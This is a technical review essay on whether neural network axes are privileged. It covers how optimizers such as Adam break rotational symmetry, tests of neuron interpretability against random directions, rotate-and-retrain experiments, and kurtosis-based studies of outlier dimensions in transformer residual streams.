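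An optimizer that takes the steepest step of a fixed size is equivariant if rotations never change the norm used to measure that size. The norm associated with Adam is the largest entry in absolute value, which is 4 for $(3,4)$ but 5 for $(5,0)$, a rotation of the same vector. Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, corresponds to the spectral norm, which is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector and doesn't change under rotation.

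Singh applied these ideas to nine optimizers, treating those that remember past gradients separately. Four passed:

- **Gradient descent** passes, with or without momentum, because it only adds up gradients.
- **Scalar-Adam** replaces Adam's separate averages of squared gradients with one average over all the weights. A rotation doesn't change the sum of the squares.
- **Muon** writes the averaged gradient as $A\Sigma B^\top$, its singular value decomposition, and uses $AB^\top$ as the update. A rotation of the gradient on the right changes only $B$, and the update rotates accordingly.
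- **Shampoo** multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. Rotating the gradients leaves one of these matrices unchanged and rotates the other to match.

Training with Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion or Adafactor depends on the choice of basis. The first four compute each weight's update as a nonlinear function of that weight's own gradients. Adafactor estimates the squared gradients from their row and column sums, and the column sums depend on the basis.

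### Does the broken symmetry change the solution?

Singh first compared the optimizers on matrix sensing, where the learner must reconstruct a hidden matrix from random weighted sums of its entries. The matrix was 40 by 40 but had rank 3, so 231 numbers were enough to specify it. The learner received 462 of these sums. Infinitely many matrices fit them, including many of much higher rank, and the optimizer determines which one the learner finds.

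Gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions when the initial weights are small. It enlarges each singular direction at a rate proportional to its current size, so it fits the strongest directions first. Adam weakens this ordering by giving weak coordinates relatively large steps.

The table shows averages over three seeds. Recovery error is the distance between the learned and hidden matrices divided by the size of the hidden matrix. Effective rank measures how widely spread the learned matrix's singular values are.

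| Optimizer | Rotation-equivariant | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The two groups did not overlap on any seed. But Singh chose each learning rate by its recovery error on the same three seeds. Choosing the rate that fitted the measurements fastest instead raised Muon's error to 0.91. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates, so its poor result did not depend on this choice.

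Other results show that equivariance alone does not determine how well an optimizer recovers the matrix. Signum recovered it almost perfectly when Singh ran it for longer with a decaying learning rate. On larger matrices, Shampoo with a fixed damping constant did worse than Adam at four of five sizes. Singh also built an equivariant optimizer whose error on the original task, 0.61, was higher than Adam's.

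Unlike scalar-Adam, Adam gives weights different step sizes and breaks the rotational symmetry. To separate these two effects, Singh averaged the squared gradients over each row of $U$ and $V$. Step sizes still differ between rows, but this version is equivariant because a rotation mixes only the entries within a row and doesn't change their sum of squares. Its recovery error was 0.461, compared with 0.570 for Adam and 0.201 for scalar-Adam on the same grid of learning rates. Restoring the symmetry closed about 30 per cent of the gap in recovery and about 60 per cent of the gap in effective rank. The 30 per cent is a rough estimate, because the standard deviation over the three seeds was 0.106, almost as large as the improvement.

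In a further experiment, Singh changed only the starting basis, running Adam on each of 12 sensing problems and then again from rotated copies of the same initial weights. Signed permutations changed the learned matrix only by rounding error. General rotations moved the initial weights just as far but changed the learned matrix by about a third of its size, so Adam depended on the axes in every run. Yet the recovery error was on average no better or worse after rotation. Singh explains that the random initial weights had no preferred direction, so no basis could be better for Adam on average.

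Reducing the learning rate doesn't make Adam converge to gradient descent's solution either. Singh used both methods to fill in missing entries in satellite and aerial images with many spectral bands, and compared the resulting matrices at equal training loss. As he reduced the learning rate, the distance between Adam's matrix and gradient descent's levelled off at roughly 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates. Scalar-Adam's matrix was far closer to gradient descent's. When each method used its best learning rate, neither Adam nor gradient descent consistently predicted the missing entries better.

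### Rotated copies of an attention head

The query and key vectors of an attention head offer a cleaner test inside a transformer, because without rotary position embedding, applying the same rotation to both leaves the network's output unchanged. Singh trained pairs of two-layer transformers, with four heads per layer and no biases, to add numbers modulo 47. The two networks in each pair, which he calls twins, started with the same weights, except that he had rotated the queries and keys of every head in one of them. Both trained on the same data in the same order.

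Rounding errors can also make two runs drift apart, so as a control, Singh trained pairs that differed by a random perturbation of about $10^{-7}$ instead of a rotation. An optimizer breaks the symmetry if the rotated pairs drift apart more than the perturbed pairs.

With Adam, the relative difference between the rotated twins' outputs was 0.0036 after one step, about 10,000 times the difference between the noise twins' outputs. At the end of training it was 0.77, compared with 0.000016 for the noise twins. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines how a head compares positions and does not depend on the basis of the queries and keys, differed by 56 per cent on average between the rotated twins. So the rotated twins had learned different attention patterns, not just rotated versions of the same ones.

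With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins stayed together to within rounding error. With Muon, they drifted far apart, but the noise twins drifted equally far, so numerical instability caused the drift, not the rotation. The split after Adam's first step also appeared in six-layer models, including one trained on text.

The twins' accuracy on held-out sums differed by at most 0.23 percentage points, although it was only about 40 per cent for every optimizer. In the text model, Singh aligned the twins' attention heads and averaged their weights, which raised the loss by 0.052 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Averaging two models with unrelated initial weights raised it by 1.72 nats. Changing the basis of the attention heads therefore produced only a small part of the usual difference between two runs.

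These experiments show convincingly that Adam's result depends on the axes, but they do not show that Adam aligns features with them. The rank of a matrix and the two products that Singh compared are the same in every basis, so none of these measurements could detect a feature lining up with one hidden coordinate. Singh's paper is also a single-author preprint, and most of its networks are small.

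### Small rotations of the data

DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the data instead of the hidden layer. One class had two clusters of points on the right of the plane, one above the other, and the second class had a single cluster on the left. The best possible boundary between the classes bends around the left cluster. Earlier work had shown that a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary on this task when trained with gradient descent, but a bent one, closer to the best, when trained with Adam.

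DePavia and colleagues rotated all the points by $\pi/32$, less than 6 degrees. Adam then also learned a straight boundary, but it was farther from the best boundary than gradient descent's. Gradient descent did no worse after the rotation, because its boundary rotates with the data.

A small rotation can have a large effect because the sign of a number jumps at zero. Rotating the gradient $(5,0)$ by $\pi/32$ gives about $(4.98,\,0.49)$, but Adam's first step turns by about 45 degrees, from $(1,0)$ to about $(1,1)$. DePavia and colleagues proved their result for sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and resembles Adam without its running averages. They proved that for any non-trivial rotation there is a version of the task on which the boundary becomes straight. Adam behaved similarly in their experiments, including when they added biases and trained all the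 layers.

They could also restore the bent boundary by changing the axes in which Adam runs. Before training, they estimated the average of $\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$ over randomly chosen weights and used its eigenvectors as the new axes. Adam still treats each coordinate separately, but these axes rotate with the data, so the outcome no longer depends on the original coordinates.

Singh's random starting weights had no preferred axes, so rotating them changed Adam's solution without making it better or worse on average. The three clusters do have preferred axes, and Adam performed better when its coordinates matched them. Adam's dependence on the axes therefore helps on some problems but not others. DePavia and colleagues rotated only the network's inputs, not the neuron axes, so their result does not show that hidden features align with individual neurons.

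### The two sides of a weight matrix

In a transformer's MLP, the matrix that feeds the hidden layer has one row for each neuron and one column for each coordinate of the residual stream. Adam keeps a separate average for every entry, so its updates depend on both sets of axes, whereas the activation function depends only on the neuron axes.

*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) proposes that an optimizer should have the same symmetries as the weights it updates. For gated MLPs, these symmetries are permutations of the neurons and rotations of the residual stream. An update that rescales each neuron's row according to the row's length respects both. The table compares this update with Adam and Muon.

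| Axes | Set apart by the activation function | Set apart by Adam | Set apart by Muon | Set apart by row rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Residual stream | no | yes | no | no |

If neurons in an Adam-trained MLP each carry a single feature, either the activation function or the optimizer could be the cause. Training with Muon instead rules out the optimizer for the matrices Muon updates. In the residual stream, Adam is still the main suspected cause of the unusually large coordinates.

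A model described as "trained with Muon" may still have been trained partly with Adam. Lau and Su note that Muon users often keep Adam for the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, and for the output matrix, which turns vectors into predictions. Both matrices use the coordinates of the residual stream directly, so Adam can still make those coordinates special. Anyone who tests such a model needs to know which optimizer updated each matrix.

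Lau and Su also tested whether matching the symmetry helps training. They trained several language models on 10 billion tokens each. One had about 1.1 billion parameters and was modelled on Gemma 3. In this model, they used Muon for the MLP matrices and varied the optimizer for the embedding and output matrices. The final validation loss was 2.776 with AdamW (Adam with weight decay applied separately) and 2.743 with row rescaling. They then replaced Muon in the MLPs with an update that rescales each neuron's weights before a Muon-like step. This lowered the loss to 2.756 with AdamW and 2.725 with row rescaling.

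In a smaller model based on Qwen3, the same change to the MLPs helped with two of the three optimizers used for the embedding and output matrices, and slightly hurt with the third, AdamW. Lau and Su suggest that the new update compensates for differences in gradient size between neurons. That would be a reason to design optimizers that treat neurons as separate units, whatever each neuron represents. They describe their results as support for the principle rather than an exhaustive benchmark, and they measured loss and training stability, not the features that individual neurons represent.

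## Testing neurons inside one trained network

An activation function singles out its axes before training begins, but researchers have to examine the trained network to learn what those axes represent. They have either compared neurons with other directions in the same layer or rotated the layer and tested how well the rest of the network can adapt. Both tests use a single trained network, so the results don't depend on whether another run would produce the same neurons.

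### Random directions in image networks

In the early 2010s, researchers often interpreted a neuron by looking at the images that activated it most strongly. If $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activation vector for image $x$, and $e_i$ is the unit vector along axis $i$, these images have the largest $\langle\phi(x),e_i\rangle$. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$ and looked at the images with the largest $\langle\phi(x),v\rangle$.

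Random directions in a layer's activation space seemed as meaningful as individual neurons. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most activated one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those that scored highest along one random direction shared a round stroke at the top. The result was the same in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning is in the activation space as a whole. They based this on rows of example images, which they judged by eye.

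Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. In a convolutional network, each neuron produces a map of activations across the image, so its map can be compared with the labelled regions. They scored each neuron as follows:

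1. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions in the whole dataset.
2. Enlarge the neuron's map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that this region shares with the labelled region by the area that either of them covers, adding up both areas over the dataset. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
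4. If the highest IoU exceeds 0.04, count the neuron as a detector for that concept.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has a detector for. The cut-off is lenient, because two regions of the same size only need to share about 8 per cent of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

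They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a network trained to recognise scenes. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer detectors than the original, though it should have had about as many if most directions in the space were interpretable. When they turned the layer gradually towards the random axes, the count fell as the rotation grew. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of detectors fell in both.

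The two groups probably disagree because they looked at different parts of each direction's range. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 dog images and 0 on all others, and another does the same for 100 wheel images. Along the direction $(0.8,\,0.6)$, the dog images score 8 and the wheel images score 6. The top 100 images are all dogs, so someone who looks only at those would conclude that the direction detects dogs. But a threshold of 5 also includes the wheel images. If we treat whole images as the regions, the direction's IoU with dogs is 0.5, compared with 1 for the dog neuron.

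Zhou and colleagues found a real case of this kind. The top images for one mixture of neurons consistently showed heads, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues had acknowledged that their analysis covered only a subset of inputs and did not explain how a direction behaves on the rest.

The studies also defined meaning differently. A person looking at a row of images can name any property the images share, whereas a direction in *Network Dissection* has to match a concept chosen in advance, even if it tracks a real property missing from the list. Human raters might have helped to separate these explanations. Bau and colleagues' raters agreed with a description based on the top image patches for 194 of the 256 neurons in this layer, but they rated only neurons, so there is no comparable figure for random directions.

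The 80 per cent drop is still good evidence that training had aligned many features with neurons in this layer. It doesn't show that the neuron axes are the best possible ones, because a random basis is a weak comparison. It also doesn't show that the activation function alone produced the alignment. AlexNet's activation function is the same throughout training, but Zhou and colleagues saw detectors for objects and their parts begin to appear only after about 10,000 steps.

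Zhou and colleagues also found significantly fewer detectors when they added batch normalisation, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Batch normalisation rescales each coordinate separately during training, so the drop suggests that operations of this kind do not always push features further towards the axes. They suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its representations as it trains, but they did not test this. The result still shows that two networks with equally privileged axes can differ considerably in how many recognisable features lie on them.

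### Random and learned directions in language models

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the final-layer vectors of BERT, a language model from 2018, by looking at the sentences that scored highest along a given direction. They found that a single coordinate or a linear combination of coordinates could appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encoded something more complex.

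This is poor evidence against individual neurons being meaningful, because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of BERT's final vectors. Looking only at the highest-scoring sentences could also have hidden a difference, as it apparently did with images.

More recently, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found a subtle preference for the original axes of the residual stream, much weaker than in convolutional networks or in the parts of the human brain that handle perception. The paper proposes testing whether MLP neurons are the source of this preference. It also warns that a privileged axis need not have a single meaning.

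Any score for the interpretability of neurons needs a random baseline, because some popular scores may not distinguish learned directions from random ones well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream while restricting what the autoencoders could learn. In some versions, they froze the directions, or the patterns that activated them, at random values. In another, they let each direction move but kept it at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

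The directions that could move were less random than this sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of the main model that Korznikov and colleagues studied, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Even when the directions were fully frozen, training could adjust other parts. So the experiment doesn't show that a plain random direction is as interpretable as a learned one. But it means that a high score for neurons, with nothing to compare it with, is little evidence that their axes are special.

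MLP neurons get their best results in tests of which units the model uses. To find the units behind subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues replaced the activation of every unit outside a chosen set with its average value. Leaving about 200 MLP neurons unchanged preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Sparse autoencoder features needed sets of about the same size once the researchers switched to a better method for ranking units. Neurons also had a large advantage over the coordinates of the MLP's output, both in this model and in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

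Some individual neurons also had a clear effect. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a set of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

Neurons do worse on tests of how well a description fits them. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gave features learned from the activations after the MLP an interpretability score of about 0.6, roughly four times the score for neurons. The causal evidence is compatible with this if neurons do worse than learned features mainly outside their strongest activations, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found. A small set of neurons can therefore account for one behaviour even if each also does different things on other inputs.

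In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) give a more direct reason to think that a neuron is not always the smallest useful unit. They used rotations to split the weights of individual neurons into several directions, each strongly associated with a few words in the model's vocabulary. Removing one of these directions stopped the neuron from responding to a particular trigger or from promoting a particular concept. The rotations mix the numbers within one neuron's weights, not the neurons of a layer, so they don't show that the neuron axes are arbitrary.

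In language models, neurons compare well with learned features as units of computation but less well as units of description. Neither finding shows whether neurons beat random directions, the comparison Bau and colleagues made in AlexNet. Learned features are harder to beat than random directions because training selects them to be sparse. A closer equivalent to the AlexNet test would be to rotate the MLP's hidden vector and repeat the search for small sets of units along the rotated axes. Rotation would preserve the vector's width and information, so only the choice of axes could explain a difference in the results.

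### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

Bau and colleagues rotated a layer to see how its contents looked from other axes. Brown and colleagues rotated layers to see whether the network could still do its job. They began with a Myrtle-CNN, a small convolutional network that they had trained with SGD to 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Because SGD is rotation-equivariant, the optimizer could not be the source of any special axes. The experiment had three steps:

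1. They multiplied the first layer's pre-activations (the numbers that enter the activation function) by a random rotation $O_1$. The layer then produced $\sigma(O_1A_1x)$ instead of $\sigma(A_1x)$, where $A_1x$ stands for the original pre-activations.
2. They froze this layer and retrained all the layers above it on the same training data.
3. They rotated the second layer in the same way, froze the first two layers, and retrained the rest. They continued upwards through the network.

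Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy, and the error grew as they froze more layers. When they instead gave the frozen layers random weights, drawn from the same distribution as the weights of a new network, the error rose by about as much as it had with the rotated layers. When they rotated and froze only one layer at a time, the error still rose significantly, and more so for later layers.

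It may seem surprising that a rotated layer is no better than an untrained one, given that a rotation preserves every length and angle in the pre-activations. The weights suggest a reason. Row $i$ of $A_1$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$, and training has adjusted each row so that the neuron's threshold falls in a useful place. Row $i$ of $O_1A_1$ is a random mixture of all the rows. What survives is

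$$(O_1A_1)^\top(O_1A_1) = A_1^\top A_1,$$

which determines how strongly the layer as a whole responds to each input. If this overall response were most of what training had achieved, the rotated layers should have clearly outperformed random ones. They did not, so much of the benefit of training must have depended on where individual neurons placed their thresholds.

The experiment also fits well with Bird's work on activation functions that act along unusual axes. Bird's networks used these axes from the start of training and adapted to them, whereas Brown and colleagues in effect changed the axes after training and prevented the layer from adjusting. Together, the results suggest that a layer adapts to whichever axes its activation function uses, and that the original coordinates have no inherent advantage.

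### How the design decides the result

Anyone repeating the experiment has to decide where to put the rotation. If it comes after the activation function, the next layer receives $O\sigma(Ax)$, and changing that layer's weights from $W$ to $WO^{-1}$ recovers the original network exactly. Zhou and colleagues ran this version on AlexNet. They froze the network up to the pooling step after the last convolutional layer, rotated that step's output, and retrained the three remaining layers from new initial weights. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it.

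This does not contradict Brown and colleagues. The 0.2-point difference shows only that training can compensate for the rotation, which the algebra guarantees is possible, and the same would happen whether or not the neurons were meaningful. Accuracy also can't be used to measure interpretability, because a random rotation removed most of the detectors from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, yet a rotation just after that layer reduced accuracy by almost nothing.

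The choice of matrix matters as much as its position. Permutations make a good control because the next layer can cancel them exactly, whether they are applied before or after the activation function. If accuracy falls after a permutation, the cause is the retraining, not the axes. Godfrey and colleagues included this kind of control in the experiment described earlier, comparing random rotations with matrices whose effect the next layer can cancel even after ReLU. The random weights used by Brown and colleagues are the opposite extreme, because the frozen layers then contribute nothing learned.

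The rotated weights $OA$ must also be frozen, because otherwise gradient descent could change them back into $A$, or into some other set that works well. High accuracy would then show that the network can recover from a bad starting point, not that its features work along any axes. The number of layers left to retrain also affects the result, because several nonlinear layers can repair damage that a single matrix cannot.

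The greater damage in later layers is hard to interpret because a rotation near the output leaves fewer layers to compensate for it. The error could therefore rise more there even if the axes mattered equally throughout the network. Early layers may also be unusually easy to replace. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which using random weights in early layers only slightly reduced a vision network's accuracy. One way to separate these explanations would be to rotate each layer while keeping the same number of trainable layers above it.

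With these choices, the experiment shows that a randomly chosen basis is much worse than the learned one, but not that the learned one is unique. Every permutation of the neurons is equally good, and Brown and colleagues found noticeably different neurons when they trained networks from other seeds. A network could have many good bases, but if they are rare among all possible rotations, a random draw will almost never produce one.

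The result also does not show that each neuron carries a single feature. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, eight features sometimes shared five neurons, but training had still fitted the weights to a ReLU acting along those axes, so a random rotation would probably damage these networks too. The retraining test can therefore show that a layer's computation depends on its axes, but identifying what the axes represent requires a comparison like the one in *Network Dissection*.

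### Training towards or away from given axes

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained new networks instead of damaging a finished one. They trained them to classify CIFAR-10 images while moving one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. They measured alignment with SoftMatch, a score that Khosla and Williams developed for matching the neurons of two layers.

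The conference abstract describes 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle-CNNs, each trained for 20 epochs. In every layer, the networks that moved towards the reference classified images more accurately than those that moved away from it ($p<10^{-4}$), and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Each statistical test has 18 degrees of freedom, which implies that it compared 20 networks. This would fit ten networks trained in each direction per layer, across five AlexNet layers and four Myrtle-CNN layers.

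Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that certain axes help a network with a nonlinear activation function perform its task. But SoftMatch, as they say, depends on both individual neurons and the population as a whole. Its score can therefore also change when the population's geometry changes. That geometry consists of the distances and angles between the population's responses to different inputs, and it does not depend on the choice of axes.

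If the reference layer has one neuron for cats and one for dogs, a new network could lower its alignment score by rotating these two features by 45 degrees, which would preserve the geometry. It could also lower the score by representing brightness and background colour instead, but that would discard information it needs for classification. Accuracy would then fall even in a network with no activation functions, where the axes have no significance.

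The same problem affects the networks that moved towards the reference. If the reference had already learned to classify the images, matching its geometry would give the new network useful information about the classes, whichever axes it used. The wider gap in deeper layers doesn't resolve this, because the geometry there is usually more closely tied to the classes, so disrupting it should do more harm. Comparing the two groups also doesn't show whether moving towards the reference improved accuracy or moving away from it reduced it. A third group with no alignment objective would help answer that.

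Researchers could address the main problem by training some networks to match the reference layer's activations and others to match a randomly rotated copy. Both targets have the same geometry, so if the networks reproduced it equally well, a difference in accuracy would suggest that the axes affect performance. Until someone runs this control, the rotate-and-retrain experiment remains the stronger evidence of that effect, because its rotation leaves the geometry of the pre-activations unchanged.

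## Training with rotated coordinates or rotation-equivariant methods

Rotating a trained network can show that its computation depends on the axes, but not which part of the design or training is responsible. To find out, researchers remove one suspected cause, train a new network, and check whether any axes still stand out. Most of this work studies the residual stream of language models, where the activation function can't be directly responsible. A few experiments replace the activation function, and these are relevant to hidden neurons.

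### Measuring special axes with kurtosis

The usual measure for the residual stream is kurtosis. For the numbers $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ with mean $\mu$, it is

$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

The fourth power gives extreme values a lot of weight, and the denominator removes the effect of the vector's scale. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so some papers subtract 3 and report the result as excess kurtosis.

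To test whether a layer's axes have a special role, researchers treat the coordinates of each activation vector as a sample, calculate its kurtosis, and average the result over many tokens. In their 2023 study of the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues explain why the average should be about 3 if the axes have no special role. In that case, each feature points in a random direction, which can be generated by drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the vector. An activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions, so its coordinates are also roughly Gaussian, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

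Suppose that a vector has 1,280 coordinates, one equal to 20 and the rest drawn from a standard Gaussian. The mean is close to zero. Each ordinary coordinate adds about 1 to the sum of squares and 3 to the sum of fourth powers, while the outlier adds 400 and 160,000. The kurtosis is therefore about

$$\frac{(1279\times3+160{,}000)/1280}{\big((1279+400)/1280\big)^2}\approx\frac{128}{1.72}\approx74.$$

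A random rotation spreads the outlier over all the coordinates, typically adding only $20/\sqrt{1280}\approx0.56$ to each. The vector's length doesn't change, but its kurtosis falls to about 3.

A high kurtosis doesn't show what the special coordinates represent. Another vector of the same width, with 51 coordinates drawn from a standard Gaussian and the rest zero, has a kurtosis of about 75, almost the same as the first vector's. Each of those 51 coordinates could represent a different property of the input, while the outlier in the first vector might equal 20 for every input and so carry no information. A kurtosis of 3 isn't decisive either, because features with Gaussian activations could lie exactly on the axes and still give that value, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

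The test doesn't suit activations taken right after a ReLU. If a neuron's input is standard Gaussian noise, its output has a variance of 0.341 and a fourth central moment of 0.628, so the kurtosis is $0.628/0.341^2\approx5.4$. An untrained layer can therefore fail the test. Comparing the result with a rotated copy doesn't help, because rotation also brings the kurtosis of the noise down to about 3. The relevant baseline for such a layer is noise passed through the same activation function.

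### Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain the unusually large coordinates that other researchers had found in big transformers. They trained a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates, and ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outlier dimensions, and later layers had more. The activations' kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

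They first suspected LayerNorm, because its mean subtraction and separate gains depend on the axes. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, which removes both dependencies. The new model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. So the outliers didn't require LayerNorm's dependence on the axes.

The second possible explanation was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose detail when they add a small number to a large one, so training might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, they took the model with the modified normalisation and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The rotation changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but in practice it raised the loss on average. The increase was tiny compared with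 the baseline of 3.02 nats and much smaller than the variation between seeds.

That test covers only the finished model, and rounding might still have mattered for the gradients during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. If $F_i(r)$ is the vector that block $i$ would normally add to the stream $r$, the shared-rotation model used the same rotation $R$ throughout:

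$$r \leftarrow r + R^\top F_i(Rr).$$

The independent-rotations model used a different rotation for every read and every write. Both models could represent the same functions as the original and reached the same loss. The learning curves differed slightly early on but converged to within noise after about a billion tokens. In both models, the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3.

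The equal loss of the shared-rotation model is limited evidence, because the two models must train identically unless rounding matters. If we multiply the rotated model's update rule by $R$ and write $s = Rr$, we get $s \leftarrow s + F_i(s)$, which is the ordinary model. But the rotation separates two sets of coordinates that normally coincide, those that store the stream and those that the layers' weights use. When Elhage and colleagues measured the activations after the rotation, just before the first MLP matrix, the tails were about as heavy as in the original model. The outliers were now in the coordinates that the weights use, where Adam operates, and had disappeared from the coordinates where the model adds up the stream. This is strong evidence that rounding in the stream does not cause the outliers.

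The independent-rotations model did change training, because each layer now read from and wrote to the residual stream along different axes. Only small tails remained in the layers' own coordinates, mostly in the early layers. Elhage and colleagues infer that a single layer has only a slight effect, and that large outliers appear when many layers use the same axes. The loss was unchanged, so the model doesn't need shared axes to perform well.

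They tentatively blamed Adam because it was the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation. But they did not train a model with another optimizer, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus later made the missing comparison by training a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of children's stories simple enough for a very small model to learn to write coherently. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 by the end of training with Adam but stayed at about zero throughout with SGD and momentum.

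Poor training can't explain why the SGD model had lower kurtosis, because Caples and Neuhaus trained both models to the same loss. SGD usually trains transformers slowly, and here it needed about 16 times as many steps.

They concluded that Adam was the primary cause of the outliers, and the evidence for this is good in this small model. But replacing Adam with SGD removes both the optimizer's dependence on the axes and its separate step size for each weight. A more precise experiment would keep Adam and change only the axes along which it works.

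### Running Adam along other axes

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made this change with an optimizer they call OrthoAdam. It gives each parameter (a weight matrix, for example) its own random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which stays fixed during training. At each step, the optimizer:

1. calculates the gradient $g$ in the usual coordinates and rotates it to $Qg$;
2. updates both of Adam's running averages in the rotated coordinates and calculates the step there;
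3. rotates the step back with $Q^\top$ and applies it to the original weights.

Adam's adaptive step sizes remain, but they no longer follow the coordinates of the weights.

Kaul and colleagues tested OrthoAdam on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, and also varied the normalisation and the attention softmax. An ordinary softmax makes each attention head's weights sum to 1, even when no token is relevant, and many heads put most of that weight on the first token. Adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax allows a head to attend to almost nothing. The table shows some of their results. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others.

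| Optimizer | Normalisation gain | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | single | modified | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | single | modified | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | single | modified | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | single | modified | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | single | modified | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | single | ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| Adam | per coordinate | modified | 26.6 | 230.4 |
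| OrthoAdam | per coordinate | modified | 26.7 | 380.9 |

The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam in the first five rows is the best evidence that Adam's choice of axes can cause outliers. Kurtosis fell from 140 with Adam to 3 with OrthoAdam, while perplexity hardly changed. The SGD results also support Caples and Neuhaus, because SGD with momentum predicted text better than Adam here and still had a kurtosis of only 5.

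The last three rows complicate the explanation, because OrthoAdam had a higher kurtosis than Adam when each coordinate had a separate gain. Elhage and colleagues had found that outliers can arise without these gains, and OrthoAdam's results show that they can also arise without Adam's usual axes. Either the gains or Adam's axes may therefore be enough to produce outliers, so an experiment that removes only one of them can wrongly suggest that it doesn't contribute.

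The effect of the softmax is harder to explain, because it acts on attention scores and does not single out any coordinate of the stream. In longer runs, Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately from the rest. With the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis in the GPT-2-style model from 141.5 to 20.2 at later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 at the first. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam made almost no difference even at later tokens (170.0 with Adam, 169.5 with OrthoAdam). When they also modified the softmax, kurtosis at those tokens fell to 6.9.

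Kaul and colleagues treat first-token attention and outliers as separate phenomena with separate causes. The Llama-style results fit this poorly, since changing the optimizer worked only when the softmax was changed too. Perhaps the ordinary softmax promotes very large activations, and another axis-dependent operation then determines which coordinates they appear in. That operation might be OrthoAdam's implementation. A full orthogonal matrix for a parameter with a million entries would have a trillion entries, so a practical version has to use a more structured rotation, which might not remove all dependence on the original axes.

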